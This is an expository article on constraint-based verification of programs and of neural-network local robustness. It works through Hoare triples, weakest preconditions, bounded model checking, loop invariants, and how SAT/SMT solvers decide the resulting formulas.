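# Constraint-based verification of software and of neural network robustness

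## What it means to prove a program or a neural network correct

Constraint-based verification is a method for proving that software meets its specification, a precise statement of what the software must do. A verifier translates the software and its specification into a logical formula. A solver then searches for values that make the formula true, and the result shows whether any run of the software can break the specification. Computer scientists developed the method for ordinary programs. Since about 2010 they have also applied it to neural networks, mostly to prove that a small change to an input, such as slightly altered pixels in a photograph, cannot change the network's answer.

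Neural networks and program verification both go back to Alan Turing, as Albarghouthi recounts in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021). In 1948 Turing described simple machines that could learn, an early form of neural network. A year later he proved that a short program for computing factorials always stops and produces the right number.

Testing cannot replace a proof of that kind, because each test checks the software's result on only one input. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, illustrated this limit with a very simple component, a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, would take more than 10,000 years at some tens of microseconds each. Any feasible set of tests therefore covers a negligible share of the cases and may miss whole classes of awkward ones.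 Dijkstra concluded that tests can reveal bugs but can never prove that there are none.

His solution was to stop treating the multiplier as a black box. Someone who knows how a mechanism works can reason about all its inputs at once, much as we can use school algebra to prove that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² without trying any numbers. A correctness proof applies this kind of reasoning to the text of the program.

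### Preconditions, postconditions and the Hoare triple

Before anyone can prove a program correct, someone has to write down what "correct" means. The usual notation comes from Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. A precondition is a statement about the program's variables before it runs, and a postcondition is a statement about them afterwards. In the modern form of the notation, the Hoare triple

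{P} S {Q}

means that if the precondition P holds when program S starts, and S finishes, then the postcondition Q holds at the end.

Dillig's lecture slides, *Introduction to Deductive Program Verification*, give some small examples. The triple {x = 0} x := x + 1 {x = 1} is true (:= means "set to"). The triple {i = 0} while i < n do i := i + 1 {i = n} is false, because if n is −5, the loop never runs and i stays at 0. It becomes true with the weaker postcondition i ≥ n.

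The words "and S finishes" limit the triple to runs that end. Hoare's example was a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0. While y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. Hoare proved that for all non-negative integers, whenever the program finishes, x = r + y × q and r is smaller than y. If y is 0, the program subtracts zero for ever, but the triple is still true because that run never ends. Computer scientists call this kind of guarantee partial correctness. Total correctness also requires that the program always finishes, which takes a separate argument.

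Binary search has a more realistic specification. It is the standard way to find an entry, called the key, in a sorted list, and it works by repeatedly halving the part still to be searched. In *Applications of SMT solvers to Program Verification*, Bjørner and de Moura (2014) write its contract in a few lines that do not depend on how the search works. The precondition is that the list is in ascending order and that the stated length does not exceed its real length. The postcondition is that a non-negative result is a position where the key is found, and that a negative result means the key is not in the list.

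### Proof as a failed search for a counterexample

To prove a triple, a verifier looks for a way to break it. It builds a formula describing a run that starts in a state where P holds, follows the steps of S, and ends in a state where Q fails. In symbols this is

P ∧ S ∧ ¬Q

where ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and S now stands for the program rewritten as equations between its variables. The formula goes to a solver. If some assignment of values makes the formula true, the formula is satisfiable, and those values are a counterexample: a concrete input on which the program violates its specification. If no assignment does, the formula is unsatisfiable. Then no bad run exists, and the triple is proved.

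Albarghouthi has an example small enough to do by hand. The program is r := x + 1, the precondition is x ≤ 0.1 and the postcondition is r ≤ 1. The solver receives

x ≤ 0.1 ∧ r = x + 1 ∧ r > 1

and can satisfy it with x = 0.1 and r = 1.1, so the property is false. Now relax the postcondition to r ≤ 1.1. The last part of the formula becomes r > 1.1, which together with r = x + 1 forces x to be greater than 0.1. The precondition rules that out. The formula is unsatisfiable, and one line of algebra has dealt with infinitely many values of x.

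Most solvers that do this for real programs are SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers, which handle formulas that mix true/false logic with arithmetic and other theories. De Moura and Bjørner (2011), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, describe the same reversal in general terms: proving a statement means showing that its negation is unsatisfiable, and any values that satisfy the negation are a counterexample.

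Counterexamples are useful because plausible programs are often wrong. For example, the binary search printed in Bjørner and de Moura's notes, which they describe as rough, continues in the upper half of the list when the key is smaller than the middle entry. That would be right only for a list in descending order. Given the list 1, 2, 3 and the key 1, the program checks 2, then 3, and returns −1 for "not found", although the key is the first entry. The notes state that the formula derived from the program is valid, but this list makes it false.

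### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question in the class it handles. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that returned "don't know" for every program would be sound, as Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato point out in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*. A sound verifier is more useful the more true properties it proves.

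Rice's theorem, from 1951, states that no algorithm can decide a question about the behaviour of every program unless the answer is the same for all of them. Cousot and colleagues extended this result to verifiers, showing that a verifier can be sound, complete and certain to finish only for such trivial properties.

Every practical tool for general programs therefore makes some compromise. Many keep soundness but sometimes return "unknown" or rely on a person to supply part of the proof. Others limit the number of times a loop may run, so they do not examine longer runs. Commercial bug-finders such as Coverity do not aim for strong guarantees that a program is free of errors, according to Bjørner and de Moura. A clean report from such a tool is therefore not a proof, but the compromise is reasonable for a company that wants to find many bugs quickly in millions of lines of code.

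### A feed-forward network as a program

A neural network is also a program, although nobody writes its details by hand. In a feed-forward network, numbers pass through a series of layers in one direction. Each unit in a layer, or neuron, multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the results and adds a constant. It then applies a simple nonlinear function, most commonly the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

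ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) writes a whole layer as zₖ = σ(Wₖzₖ₋₁ + bₖ), where zₖ₋₁ is the list of the layer's inputs, Wₖ is the table of weights, bₖ is the list of constants and σ is the nonlinear function. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score for each class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. Training sets the weights before verification, so the verifier treats them as constants.

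Here is a toy network with two inputs, two ReLUs and two classes, A and B:

```
h1 := max(0, x1 − x2)
h2 := max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
score_A := h1
score_B := h2
```

For the input (0.8, 0.3), the scores are 0.5 and 0.1, so the network outputs A. An image classifier works the same way, with many more lines.

### Local robustness

The intended behavior of a neural network is much harder to specify than that of a program such as binary search, which has a short contract. No one can define mathematically which arrangements of pixels show a cat, and Albarghouthi observes that this is why people use a trained network. Without such a definition, researchers cannot prove that an image classifier is fully correct, so they prove narrower properties.

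The most studied of these concerns adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a network give a wrong answer. In one case that Albarghouthi cites, light vandalism to a stop sign could cause a self-driving car's vision system to miss it. Local robustness rules out such changes around one chosen input x:

for all x′: if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, then class(x′) = class(x)

Here xᵢ is the i-th number in the input, such as the brightness of one pixel, and ε is the perturbation radius, the most that any single number may change. The formula fits the pattern of a Hoare triple. The precondition is that x′ lies in the box of side 2ε centered on x, the program is the network, and the postcondition is that the class stays the same.

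Albarghouthi uses handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, which have 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, and a box of radius 0.1. Each pixel can change independently, so the box includes far more than the changes in brightness he uses to introduce it. Even with only 256 shades of grey per pixel, the box around a single digit contains more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ images, compared with fewer than 10¹⁷ cases for Dijkstra's multiplier.

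Verifiers handle the box as they handle a program's inputs. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), a verifier searches the box for an input that violates the property, and it proves the property if the search shows that there is none. For local robustness, a violation is a point in the box where some other class scores at least as high as the original one.

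The toy network shows how this goes. Take x = (0.8, 0.3) and ε = 0.1, so that x1 lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.4. The input to the first ReLU, x1 − x2, is then always at least 0.3, and the ReLU passes it on unchanged. The input to the second, x1 + x2 − 1, ranges from −0.1 to 0.3. It can have either sign, which makes this an unstable neuron, and the proof needs two cases:

- If x1 + x2 − 1 is negative, B scores 0 and A scores at least 0.3.
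- If it is zero or positive, A's lead over B is (x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2 − 1) = 1 − 2·x2, which is at least 0.2.

A scores higher in both cases, so the network is locally robust at this radius. It is not robust at ε = 0.25, because that radius allows the input (0.8, 0.55), where A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.35.

On the same network, a sound method can fail to prove a true property. Suppose a verifier bounds the two scores separately at ε = 0.1. It gets a lower bound of 0.3 for A and an upper bound of 0.3 for B, so it cannot rule out a tie and has to return "unknown". Both bounds are correct, but computing them separately ignores the fact that both scores depend on the same x1 and x2. Liu and colleagues note that some methods discard such information to run faster. A verifier can also fail to reach an answer because it runs out of time. Marabou, the SMT-based verifier that *Formal Verification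 of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) applies to a classifier for use in space, can return a guarantee, a counterexample or "inconclusive".

A proof of local robustness covers only one box around one input, and it does not establish that the network classifies that input correctly. If the network mistakes an image of a 7 for a 1, a verifier may well prove that it makes the same mistake for every image in the box.

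### Where programs and networks differ

The same basic method applies to programs and neural networks, but the hard part differs. For programs, it is loops. Bjørner and de Moura name unbounded loops and recursion as the main obstacle to turning a program into a formula, since a formula of fixed length cannot list the steps of a run whose length nobody knows in advance. A verifier gets around this with a loop invariant, a statement that holds when the loop is entered and after every pass through it, but a person or a tool has to find the invariant. On the other hand, a program's author can usually write down what the program is supposed to do.

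A feed-forward network has no loops, so each operation runs exactly once and the network translates fairly directly into a formula. In tasks like image recognition, the network has no written specification, so people have to choose which properties are worth proving. For some other networks, such as those that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, experts can state some requirements in advance. Even there, Albarghouthi, like a number of others in the field, considers specification harder than verification.

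Networks are hard for a solver because there are so many cases to check. Each unstable neuron can be in one of two states, so k of them give up to 2ᵏ combinations. Fifty-four unstable neurons can give as many combinations as the 2⁵⁴ multiplications that Dijkstra thought hopeless to try one by one, and real networks can have thousands of such neurons. Many combinations are impossible, and a good verifier discards large groups of them at once, but there is no known way to guarantee that this will be enough. Rice's theorem does not rule out a method that always gives an answer, because a network without loops always finishes and its ReLUs have a finite number of combinations to check, but such a method may take too long. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the paper that introduced Reluplex, an early solver for ReLU networks, proved that verifying them is NP-complete, which means that every known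 complete method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

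## Turning a program into a formula

To build the formula P ∧ S ∧ ¬Q, a verifier must express the program S as equations. For the one-line program r := x + 1, the equation was r = x + 1. Most programs are harder to convert because their variables change value, they branch and loop, and their procedures call one another. The verifier removes these features one at a time, rewriting the program into simpler code until only a formula is left.

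### Single-assignment form

The assignment x := x + 1 can't be translated directly into the equation x = x + 1, which is false for every number. In the assignment, x stands for two values, one before it runs and one after. Lourenço, Frade and Pinto describe the usual remedy in *A Generalized Program Verification Workflow Based on Loop Elimination and SA Form*, which is to give each value its own name. The assignment becomes x2 := x1 + 1, which translates directly into x2 = x1 + 1. A program is in single-assignment form if no run assigns a value to the same variable more than once.

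Branches need one more step. Clarke, Kroening and Lerda, in *A Tool for Checking ANSI-C Programs*, which introduced a verifier for C called CBMC, use this example:

```
x := x + y
if x ≠ 1 then x := 2 else x := x + 1
assert x ≤ 3
```

Each assignment gets a new name, and one further name, x4, holds the value that comes out of the branch:

```
x1 = x0 + y0
x2 = 2
x3 = x1 + 1
(x1 ≠ 1 ⇒ x4 = x2) ∧ (x1 = 1 ⇒ x4 = x3)
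```

The arrow ⇒ means "implies". The formula contains the equations for both branches, although any run takes only one. The two implications ensure that x4 gets its value from the branch taken. Here x4 is 2 in either case, so adding the negated assertion, x4 > 3, makes the formula unsatisfiable, which proves the assertion.

### Weakest preconditions

Another translation works backwards from the postcondition. *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (Dijkstra, 1975) defined the weakest precondition wp(S, Q) as the condition on the starting state that is necessary and sufficient for S to finish in a state where Q holds. For example, the weakest precondition for x := x + 1 to end with x = 6 is x = 5. To prove the triple {P} S {Q}, a verifier computes wp(S, Q) and uses a solver to search for values that make P ⇒ wp(S, Q) false.

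For code without loops, computing wp(S, Q) is mechanical:

| Statement | Weakest precondition for Q |
|---|---|
| x := E | Q with E in place of x |
| S; T | wp(S, wp(T, Q)) |
| if B then S else T | (B ⇒ wp(S, Q)) ∧ (¬B ⇒ wp(T, Q)) |
| assert E | E ∧ Q |
| assume E | E ⇒ Q |
| havoc x | Q for every value of x |

The last three statements matter mainly to verifiers. A run fails at "assert E" if E is false. At "assume E", a run in which E is false stops without failing, so the verifier has nothing further to prove about it. "havoc x" gives x an arbitrary value, and the code after it must work for every possible value. A verifier can then write a whole specification into the program, with the precondition as an assumption at the start and the postcondition as an assertion at the end.

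Dijkstra's definition requires S to finish, but many verifiers use a weaker version. For example, *Weakest-Precondition of Unstructured Programs*, by Barnett and Leino, uses partial correctness, so a program counts as correct if no run fails an assertion, even if some runs never end.

### A worked example: absolute value

The following program should set y to the absolute value of x:

```
if x < 0 then y := −x else y := x
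assert y ≥ 0
```

Working backwards, the assignment rule turns y ≥ 0 into −x ≥ 0 in the first branch and x ≥ 0 in the second. The rule for conditionals combines them:

(x < 0 ⇒ −x ≥ 0) ∧ (x ≥ 0 ⇒ x ≥ 0)

There is no precondition, so this has to hold for every x. The solver receives the negation, which is true if either half fails:

(x < 0 ∧ −x < 0) ∨ (x ≥ 0 ∧ x < 0)

where ∨ means "or". Over the mathematical integers, both parts are impossible. The formula is unsatisfiable and the program is correct.

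Most computers, however, store an integer in a fixed number of bits. A signed 32-bit integer runs from −2³¹ to 2³¹ − 1, so it can be −2,147,483,648 but not +2,147,483,648. Computers usually negate such a number by flipping all its bits and adding 1. In binary, −2³¹ is a 1 followed by thirty-one 0s. Flipping the bits gives a 0 followed by thirty-one 1s, and adding 1 brings back the original number. In this arithmetic, x = −2³¹ satisfies x < 0 ∧ −x < 0, and the program returns a negative "absolute value". This input is the only counterexample among more than four billion, so a million random tests would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of hitting it.

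Both of the solver's answers are correct because they concern different arithmetic, and a proof holds only for the arithmetic in its formula. *Verification Conditions for Source-level Imperative Programs* (Frade and Pinto, 2011) uses mathematical integers and gives division by zero a fixed integer result, so a proof in its model does not rule out a crash from dividing by zero. *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing* (King, 1976) explicitly sets machine overflow aside. One of its examples is a binary search that computes the middle of a range as (L + U)/2, and with 32-bit integers that sum can overflow on a list of more than about a billion entries. CBMC, by contrast, models C variables bit by bit and checks for signed overflow errors. For neural networks, the corresponding difference is between real numbers and floating-point numbers.

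Adding the precondition x > −2³¹ repairs the absolute-value program. The proof then succeeds in both kinds of arithmetic, and callers know which input to avoid.

### Keeping the formula small

The rule for conditionals copies Q into both branches, so twenty conditionals in a row can produce 2²⁰ copies, more than a million. Replacing the copies with a short name for Q shrinks the formula, but Leino (2004) points out in *Efficient weakest preconditions* that a prover that handles the two branches separately still has to prove Q each time.

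Leino's explanation of the solution brings back single-assignment form. Once every value has its own name, a verifier can replace the assignment x2 := x1 + 1 with "assume x2 = x1 + 1". The program now contains no assignments at all, so it never changes the state, and Q holds after a statement exactly when it held before. For such programs,

wp(S, Q) = wp(S, true) ∧ (wlp(S, false) ∨ Q)

The first part means that S fails no assertion. The second part uses wlp, the "liberal" version of the weakest precondition, which tolerates failed assertions. Since wlp(S, false) means that no run gets to the end of S normally, the second part means that either no run reaches the end or Q is true. Q now appears once, and the size of the formula grows with the square of the program's size instead of exponentially. Barnett and Leino later reduced this to linear growth by giving each block of code a true/false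 variable meaning "every run from here is correct" and having each block refer to the variables of the blocks that can follow it.

### Procedure contracts

Most deductive verifiers handle a procedure call using the procedure's contract, meaning its precondition and postcondition, instead of its code. Pasting in the code would make the formula grow with every call, and for a recursive procedure the pasting might never end. Donaldson's *Static Program Verification (ctd.)* replaces a call with three steps: assert the precondition, havoc everything the procedure may change, and assume the postcondition.

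The course notes *Lecture 25* have a small example in Dafny, a programming language with built-in specifications. In outline:

```
Add(x, y)   requires x + y ≤ INT_MAX   ensures result = x + y
Min(x, y)   ensures result ≤ x and result ≤ y
F(n)        requires n < INT_MAX       ensures result ≤ 1
            m := Min(0, n);  return Add(m, 1)
```

The verifier checks F using the contracts of Min and Add, not their code. After the call to Min, it may assume that m ≤ 0 and m ≤ n. This is enough to prove Add's precondition, m + 1 ≤ INT_MAX, and then F's postcondition, m + 1 ≤ 1. Although F(5) returns exactly 1, the verifier could not prove it, because Min's contract guarantees only that the result is no larger than either input. The contract would allow Min(0, 5) to be −100.

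Contracts let programmers change the code inside one procedure without rechecking the others. But the proof of F depends on Min and Add meeting their contracts, so proving the whole program requires proving every procedure.

The translation is easy to get wrong. Donaldson describes a procedure that returns c + 1, with the postcondition that its result differs from c, and a call that stores the result in c. If a verifier havocs c (gives it an arbitrary value) and then substitutes c for "result", the postcondition becomes c ≠ c. The verifier assumes this postcondition after the call, but it is never true, so no run continues past that point and the verifier accepts any later assertion, even "assert false". Storing the result in a fresh variable and then copying it into c avoids the problem.

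### Loops: unrolling to a bound

These rules do not cover loops. The simplest way to handle a loop is to copy its body a fixed number of times and check the resulting loop-free program.

Biere, Cimatti and colleagues introduced this idea as bounded model checking in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs?* (1999), initially for circuits and other systems with finitely many states. They build a formula that is satisfiable exactly when a counterexample of length k exists, and then increase k. One of their tests was a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers, smaller than the multiplier that Dijkstra thought hopeless to test exhaustively. With one solver, they proved in about 18 minutes that all 16 output bits matched those of a reference circuit. Two versions of an established checker, which stored formulas as decision diagrams, did not finish all the bits. One had not finished the eighth bit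 after 17 hours, and the other needed more than a gigabyte of memory for the ninth.

CBMC applies the method to C. Clarke and colleagues put each copy of the loop body inside an "if" with the loop's condition, so that shorter runs can skip the remaining copies. They add an unwinding assertion after the last copy, which states that the loop condition is now false. If the solver proves this assertion, no run needs more passes, so a finding of no errors holds for every run. If the assertion fails, the bound was too small. *CBMC* (2023), a more recent description of the tool, shows it confirming that a bound of 6 is enough for a binary search.

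If a loop has no fixed limit, no bound covers every iteration, so the method can only look for bugs. CPAchecker's bounded model checker, described in *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024), reports FALSE if it finds a counterexample, TRUE only if the bound covers every loop completely, and UNKNOWN otherwise.

### Loops: following one path at a time

Bounded model checking puts all the paths through the unrolled program into one formula, while symbolic execution handles each path separately. In King's version, the program runs on symbols instead of numbers, so a variable can hold an expression such as a + b. The system also keeps a path condition, which records what must be true of the inputs for a run to follow that path. When both outcomes of a branch are possible, the execution splits in two. The absolute-value program has two paths, one with condition x < 0 and result −x, and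 the other with condition x ≥ 0 and result x.

King tried this on the binary search, using a list of five symbolic entries and a symbolic key. The search had eleven paths, five in which the key equals an entry and six in which it lies below, between or above the entries. Together they cover every sorted list of five integers and every key, if overflow is ignored.

King notes that if a program has a precondition, a postcondition and a finite number of paths, exploring all the paths amounts to proving the program correct. But when the length of the list is a symbol, there are infinitely many paths, and checking some of them is closer to very thorough testing. Even without loops, twenty independent conditionals give about a million paths. The advantage of exploring paths separately is that each query is small and every completed path comes with a description of the inputs that follow it.

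### Loops: cutting at an invariant

To cover every number of passes at once, a verifier needs a loop invariant. Course notes from the University of Washington show how to replace the loop "while C do S", with invariant I, by code that has no loop:

```
assert I
havoc every variable that S changes
assume I
if C then
    S
    assert I
    assume false
```

The havoc and the assumption after it put the program in an arbitrary state from which a pass through the loop could start. The verifier can use only the invariant and the values of variables that the loop doesn't change. If C is true, the code runs the loop body once, checks the invariant again and stops at "assume false". If C is false, the program continues after the loop. This is a proof by induction, so checking one arbitrary pass covers all of them.

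The notes use a program that adds up the integers from 0 to n − 1, where n ≥ 0. It starts with s = 0 and i = 0. While i < n, it adds i to s and then 1 to i. The invariant is s = i(i − 1)/2 and 0 ≤ i ≤ n, and the postcondition is s = n(n − 1)/2. The solver has to settle three proof obligations:

- **Entry:** the invariant holds when the loop is reached. With s and i both 0, it does.
- **Preservation:** if the invariant and the loop condition hold before a pass, the invariant holds after it. The new sum is i(i − 1)/2 + i = (i + 1)i/2, which is the invariant's formula for i + 1. Since i < n, the new i is at most n.
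- **Sufficiency:** when the loop ends, the invariant implies the postcondition. At that point i ≥ n and i ≤ n, so i = n and s = n(n − 1)/2.

The solver confirms all three, so the program is correct for every n. If a bug makes the loop add i + 1 instead of i, preservation fails, with the counterexample i = 0, s = 0, n = 1. One pass from that state gives s = 1, but the invariant requires s = 0.

A failed obligation does not always mean that the program is wrong. When the notes return to the correct program but shorten the invariant to 0 ≤ i ≤ n, sufficiency fails at i = 6, n = 6, s = 16. No real run reaches that state, because the sum for n = 6 is 15, but the shorter invariant allows it because it does not constrain s. A stronger invariant fixes this. A bad invariant can cause a false alarm, but it cannot make the verifier prove a wrong program correct, because the verifier checks the invariant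 along with the program.

Proving that the loop terminates requires one more annotation, an integer that decreases by at least 1 on every pass and cannot fall below zero. Dijkstra called this a variant function. In the summing program, n − i works. Dijkstra regarded choosing an invariant and a variant function as "invention" and applying the other rules as routine, although tools can now find many invariants automatically.

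### From Dafny to Boogie to Z3

Dafny's verifier combines most of these steps. *Lecture 25* includes a method called Triple, which is an odd way to multiply an integer by three. In outline:

```
Triple(q) returns r   requires 3 < q   ensures r = q * 3
                      if q < 5 then r := 12
                      else r := q * 2, then r := r + q
```

Dafny first translates the method and its contract into Boogie, an intermediate language designed for verification. Other verifiers, such as Viper, can also use Boogie, so their developers do not have to build their own formula generators.

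The Boogie tool then works in phases, which *Formally Validating a Practical Verification Condition Generator (extended version)* (2021) sets out. It cuts any loops, renames variables so that each gets only one value, and turns assignments into assumptions. Simplified and written by hand, Triple becomes:

```
assume 3 < q
either  assume q < 5;  assume r1 = 12;  assume r4 = r1
or      assume q ≥ 5;  assume r2 = q * 2;  assume r3 = r2 + q;  assume r4 = r3
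assert r4 = q * 3
```

Next, Boogie computes the weakest precondition and produces a verification condition, a formula whose validity implies that the method meets its contract. With the extra names substituted away, it is

3 < q ⇒ ((q < 5 ⇒ 12 = 3q) ∧ (q ≥ 5 ⇒ 2q + q = 3q))

Dafny passes the negation of this formula to Z3, the SMT solver it normally uses, and Z3 finds it unsatisfiable. In the first branch, q must be 4, the only integer between 3 and 5, and 12 is the right answer for 4. The second branch follows by algebra. If q were a real number, 4.5 would be a counterexample. If the programmer weakened the precondition to 2 < q, q = 3 would also be a counterexample, because the method would return 12 instead of 9.

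When Z3 finds such values, a debugging tool can present them to the programmer as a counterexample, as *Dafny* (Gauci, 2014) describes. If Z3 runs out of time, the programmer can often help by adding an intermediate assertion for it to prove first.

If Z3 reports that the negation is unsatisfiable, Triple is correct, provided that both translations preserved its meaning. According to *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025), earlier researchers had found soundness bugs in both Dafny's verifier and its compiler. For the Boogie stage, *Formally Validating a Practical Verification Condition Generator* presents a modified version of Boogie that produces a certificate on each run, showing that the generated formula implies the correctness of the original Boogie procedure.

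## How a solver decides the formula

An SMT solver combines a SAT solver (short for "satisfiability") with theory solvers. The SAT solver handles the formula's logical structure (its ands, ors and nots), and the theory solvers handle the statements inside that structure, such as x + y ≤ 2.

### Clauses, propagation and decisions

A SAT solver works on a list of clauses, all of which must be true. A clause is an "or" of literals, and a literal is a true/false variable or its negation. Multiplying a formula out into clauses, like brackets in algebra, can make it exponentially longer. Solvers avoid this with Tseitin's transformation, which gives each subformula its own variable. Albarghouthi compares this to a compiler breaking up a long expression with temporary variables. The result is satisfiable exactly when the original is, and its length grows linearly with the original's.

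If all but one of a clause's literals are false, the last one must be true. This rule is called unit propagation, and it sometimes solves the whole formula. In Albarghouthi's example, p ∧ (¬p ∨ r) ∧ (¬r ∨ q), the first clause makes p true, the second then makes r true, and the third makes q true.

When no clause forces a value, the solver makes a decision by picking a variable and guessing its value, then propagates again. If every literal in some clause becomes false, the solver has reached a conflict, so it goes back to the latest guess and tries the other value. If both values fail, it goes back to the guess before that, and if both values of the first guess fail, the formula is unsatisfiable. This is the DPLL algorithm, which dates from the early 1960s and is named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland.

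### Learning from conflicts

DPLL can run into the same conflict many times, because it keeps no record of what caused it. Modern SAT solvers use an extension, conflict-driven clause learning, that does keep one. Take these four clauses:

```
1.  ¬a ∨ b
2.  ¬c ∨ d
3.  ¬e ∨ ¬b ∨ f
4.  ¬e ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬f
```

Suppose the solver first guesses that a is true. Clause 1 then makes b true. The solver next guesses that c is true, and clause 2 makes d true. Finally, it guesses that e is true. Clause 3 makes f true, but clause 4 requires f to be false, so there is a conflict.

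Whatever value f has, clauses 3 and 4 can both hold only if e or b is false, so the guess about c played no part in the conflict. The solver adds this fact as a learned clause, ¬e ∨ ¬b. It then backjumps, undoing its guesses back to the earliest point where the learned clause forces a value. That point comes right after the guess about a, where b is already true, so e must be false. The backjump undoes the guess about c, which the solver can make again later if necessary.

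DPLL would have changed e and kept c. If it later switched c to false, it could guess that e is true and hit the same conflict again. With twenty irrelevant guesses in place of c, this could happen about a million times. A learned clause prevents these repeats. If a conflict arises with no guesses left to undo, the formula is unsatisfiable.

Satisfiability, like the verification of ReLU networks, is NP-complete, but solvers still do well on many large formulas from practice.

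### Adding arithmetic: DPLL(T)

A SAT solver can't tell that x ≥ 3 and x ≤ 2 contradict each other. DPLL(T), where T stands for a theory such as arithmetic, adds that knowledge one clause at a time. Take the formula

(x ≥ 3 ∨ y ≥ 3) ∧ x + y ≤ 2 ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ y ≥ 0

The solver first replaces each inequality, or atom, with a true/false variable. Let p stand for x ≥ 3, q for y ≥ 3, r for x + y ≤ 2, s for x ≥ 0 and t for y ≥ 0. The SAT solver then sees only

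(p ∨ q) ∧ r ∧ s ∧ t

Unit propagation makes r, s and t true. The SAT solver guesses that p is true, which satisfies the remaining clause, and passes the corresponding inequalities to the theory solver. The theory solver finds that x ≥ 3, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ 2 can't all hold, and returns the clause

¬p ∨ ¬r ∨ ¬t

Since r and t have to be true, p must be false, and then p ∨ q makes q true. The theory solver now receives y ≥ 3 along with the rest. This fails too, because y ≥ 3 and x ≥ 0 contradict x + y ≤ 2, and the second clause is

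¬q ∨ ¬r ∨ ¬s

This makes q false. With p and q both false, the clause p ∨ q fails, and there are no guesses left to undo, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

The first learned clause leaves out s because that contradiction does not depend on x ≥ 0. Albarghouthi presents a simpler version in which the solver rules out the whole failed assignment, which is also correct but slower. If the assignment includes twenty irrelevant atoms, ruling it out removes only one combination of their values, while a clause that omits them removes all 2²⁰.

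### Simplex by hand

For linear arithmetic, many theory solvers use a version of the simplex method, which George Dantzig developed in 1947 to find the best solution to a set of linear constraints. Verification only requires checking whether any solution exists. For example, the constraints x + y ≥ 4 and x − y ≤ 0 can be satisfied together, since x = 2 and y = 2 meets both.

The solver names each sum, which separates the constraints into equations and simple bounds:

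```
s = x + y      s ≥ 4
d = x − y      d ≤ 0
```

The equations form the tableau. The variables on the left, s and d, are basic, and their values follow from the nonbasic variables on the right. The solver starts with every variable at 0, which satisfies the equations but may break some bounds. It then repairs the bounds one at a time:

| Tableau | x | y | s | d | Broken bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
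| s = x + y, d = x − y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | s ≥ 4 |
| x = s − y, d = s − 2y | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | d ≤ 0 |
| x = (s + d)/2, y = (s − d)/2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | none |

In the first row, s is too small, and raising x would increase it. The solver therefore pivots, swapping s and x by solving the first equation for x and substituting the result into the other equation. It then updates s to 4, which makes d too large. Raising y would lower d, so the solver pivots again to swap d and y, then updates d to 0. Every bound now holds, so x = 2, y = 2 is a solution.

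If we add the constraint y ≤ 1, the solver must lower y from its current value of 2. The last row of the tableau gives y = (s − d)/2, so the solver would have to lower s or raise d, but s is already at its minimum of 4 and d at its maximum of 0. No pivot can help, so the constraints are unsatisfiable. The theory solver returns the conflict, which consists of y ≤ 1 and the two bounds that block the repair, s ≥ 4 and d ≤ 0. The method always ends with either a satisfying assignment or a conflict if the solver breaks ties by taking variables in a fixed order.

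### Farkas' lemma

Whenever linear constraints over the real numbers are unsatisfiable, there is a short proof of it. This is Farkas' lemma, which Gyula Farkas published in 1902. Write the constraints as Ax ≤ b, where A is a table of coefficients, x is the list of variables and b is the list of constants. Exactly one of the following is true:

- Some x satisfies Ax ≤ b.
- There is a list λ of non-negative multipliers such that λA = 0 and λb < 0.

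In the second case, multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding the results cancels every variable and leaves 0 ≤ c, where c is negative.

In the DPLL(T) example, all the multipliers in the first branch are 1. Adding x ≥ 3 and y ≥ 0 gives x + y ≥ 3, which contradicts x + y ≤ 2. In the simplex example, the multipliers are 1 for x + y ≥ 4, 1 for x − y ≤ 0 and 2 for y ≤ 1. The first two constraints add up to 2y ≥ 4, which contradicts 2y ≤ 2 from the third. Solvers can read the multipliers off the tableau row where the repair failed, without a separate search. Anyone can then check the result with a few multiplications and additions, which matters for the proof certificates in a later section.

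The lemma does not extend to integers. The equation 2x = 1 has a real solution but no integer one. Solvers therefore combine simplex with branch and bound. When simplex returns x = 1/2, the solver tries x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1 separately, and here both fail. For 3x − 3y = 1, splitting could go on forever, so solvers also use other tests. One such test finds that this equation has no integer solution because the left side is always a multiple of 3 and the right side is not.

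### Other theories that programs need

Programs also contain memory, function calls and machine integers, and each has its own theory.

The solver assumes nothing about an uninterpreted function except that equal inputs give equal outputs. This is useful when the proof doesn't depend on the function's details. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four constraints: e = u, e = g(f(a)), a = b and g(f(b)) ≠ u. Since a = b, the solver can infer that f(a) = f(b), and then that g(f(a)) = g(f(b)). The first two constraints then make g(f(b)) equal to u, which contradicts the fourth. Solvers can find such chains with congruence closure, which puts equal terms into groups and merges groups until nothing changes.

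The theory of arrays has two main rules. After a program writes v at position i, reading position i gives v, and reading any other position gives the old value. If the solver can't determine whether two positions are the same, it has to consider both cases.

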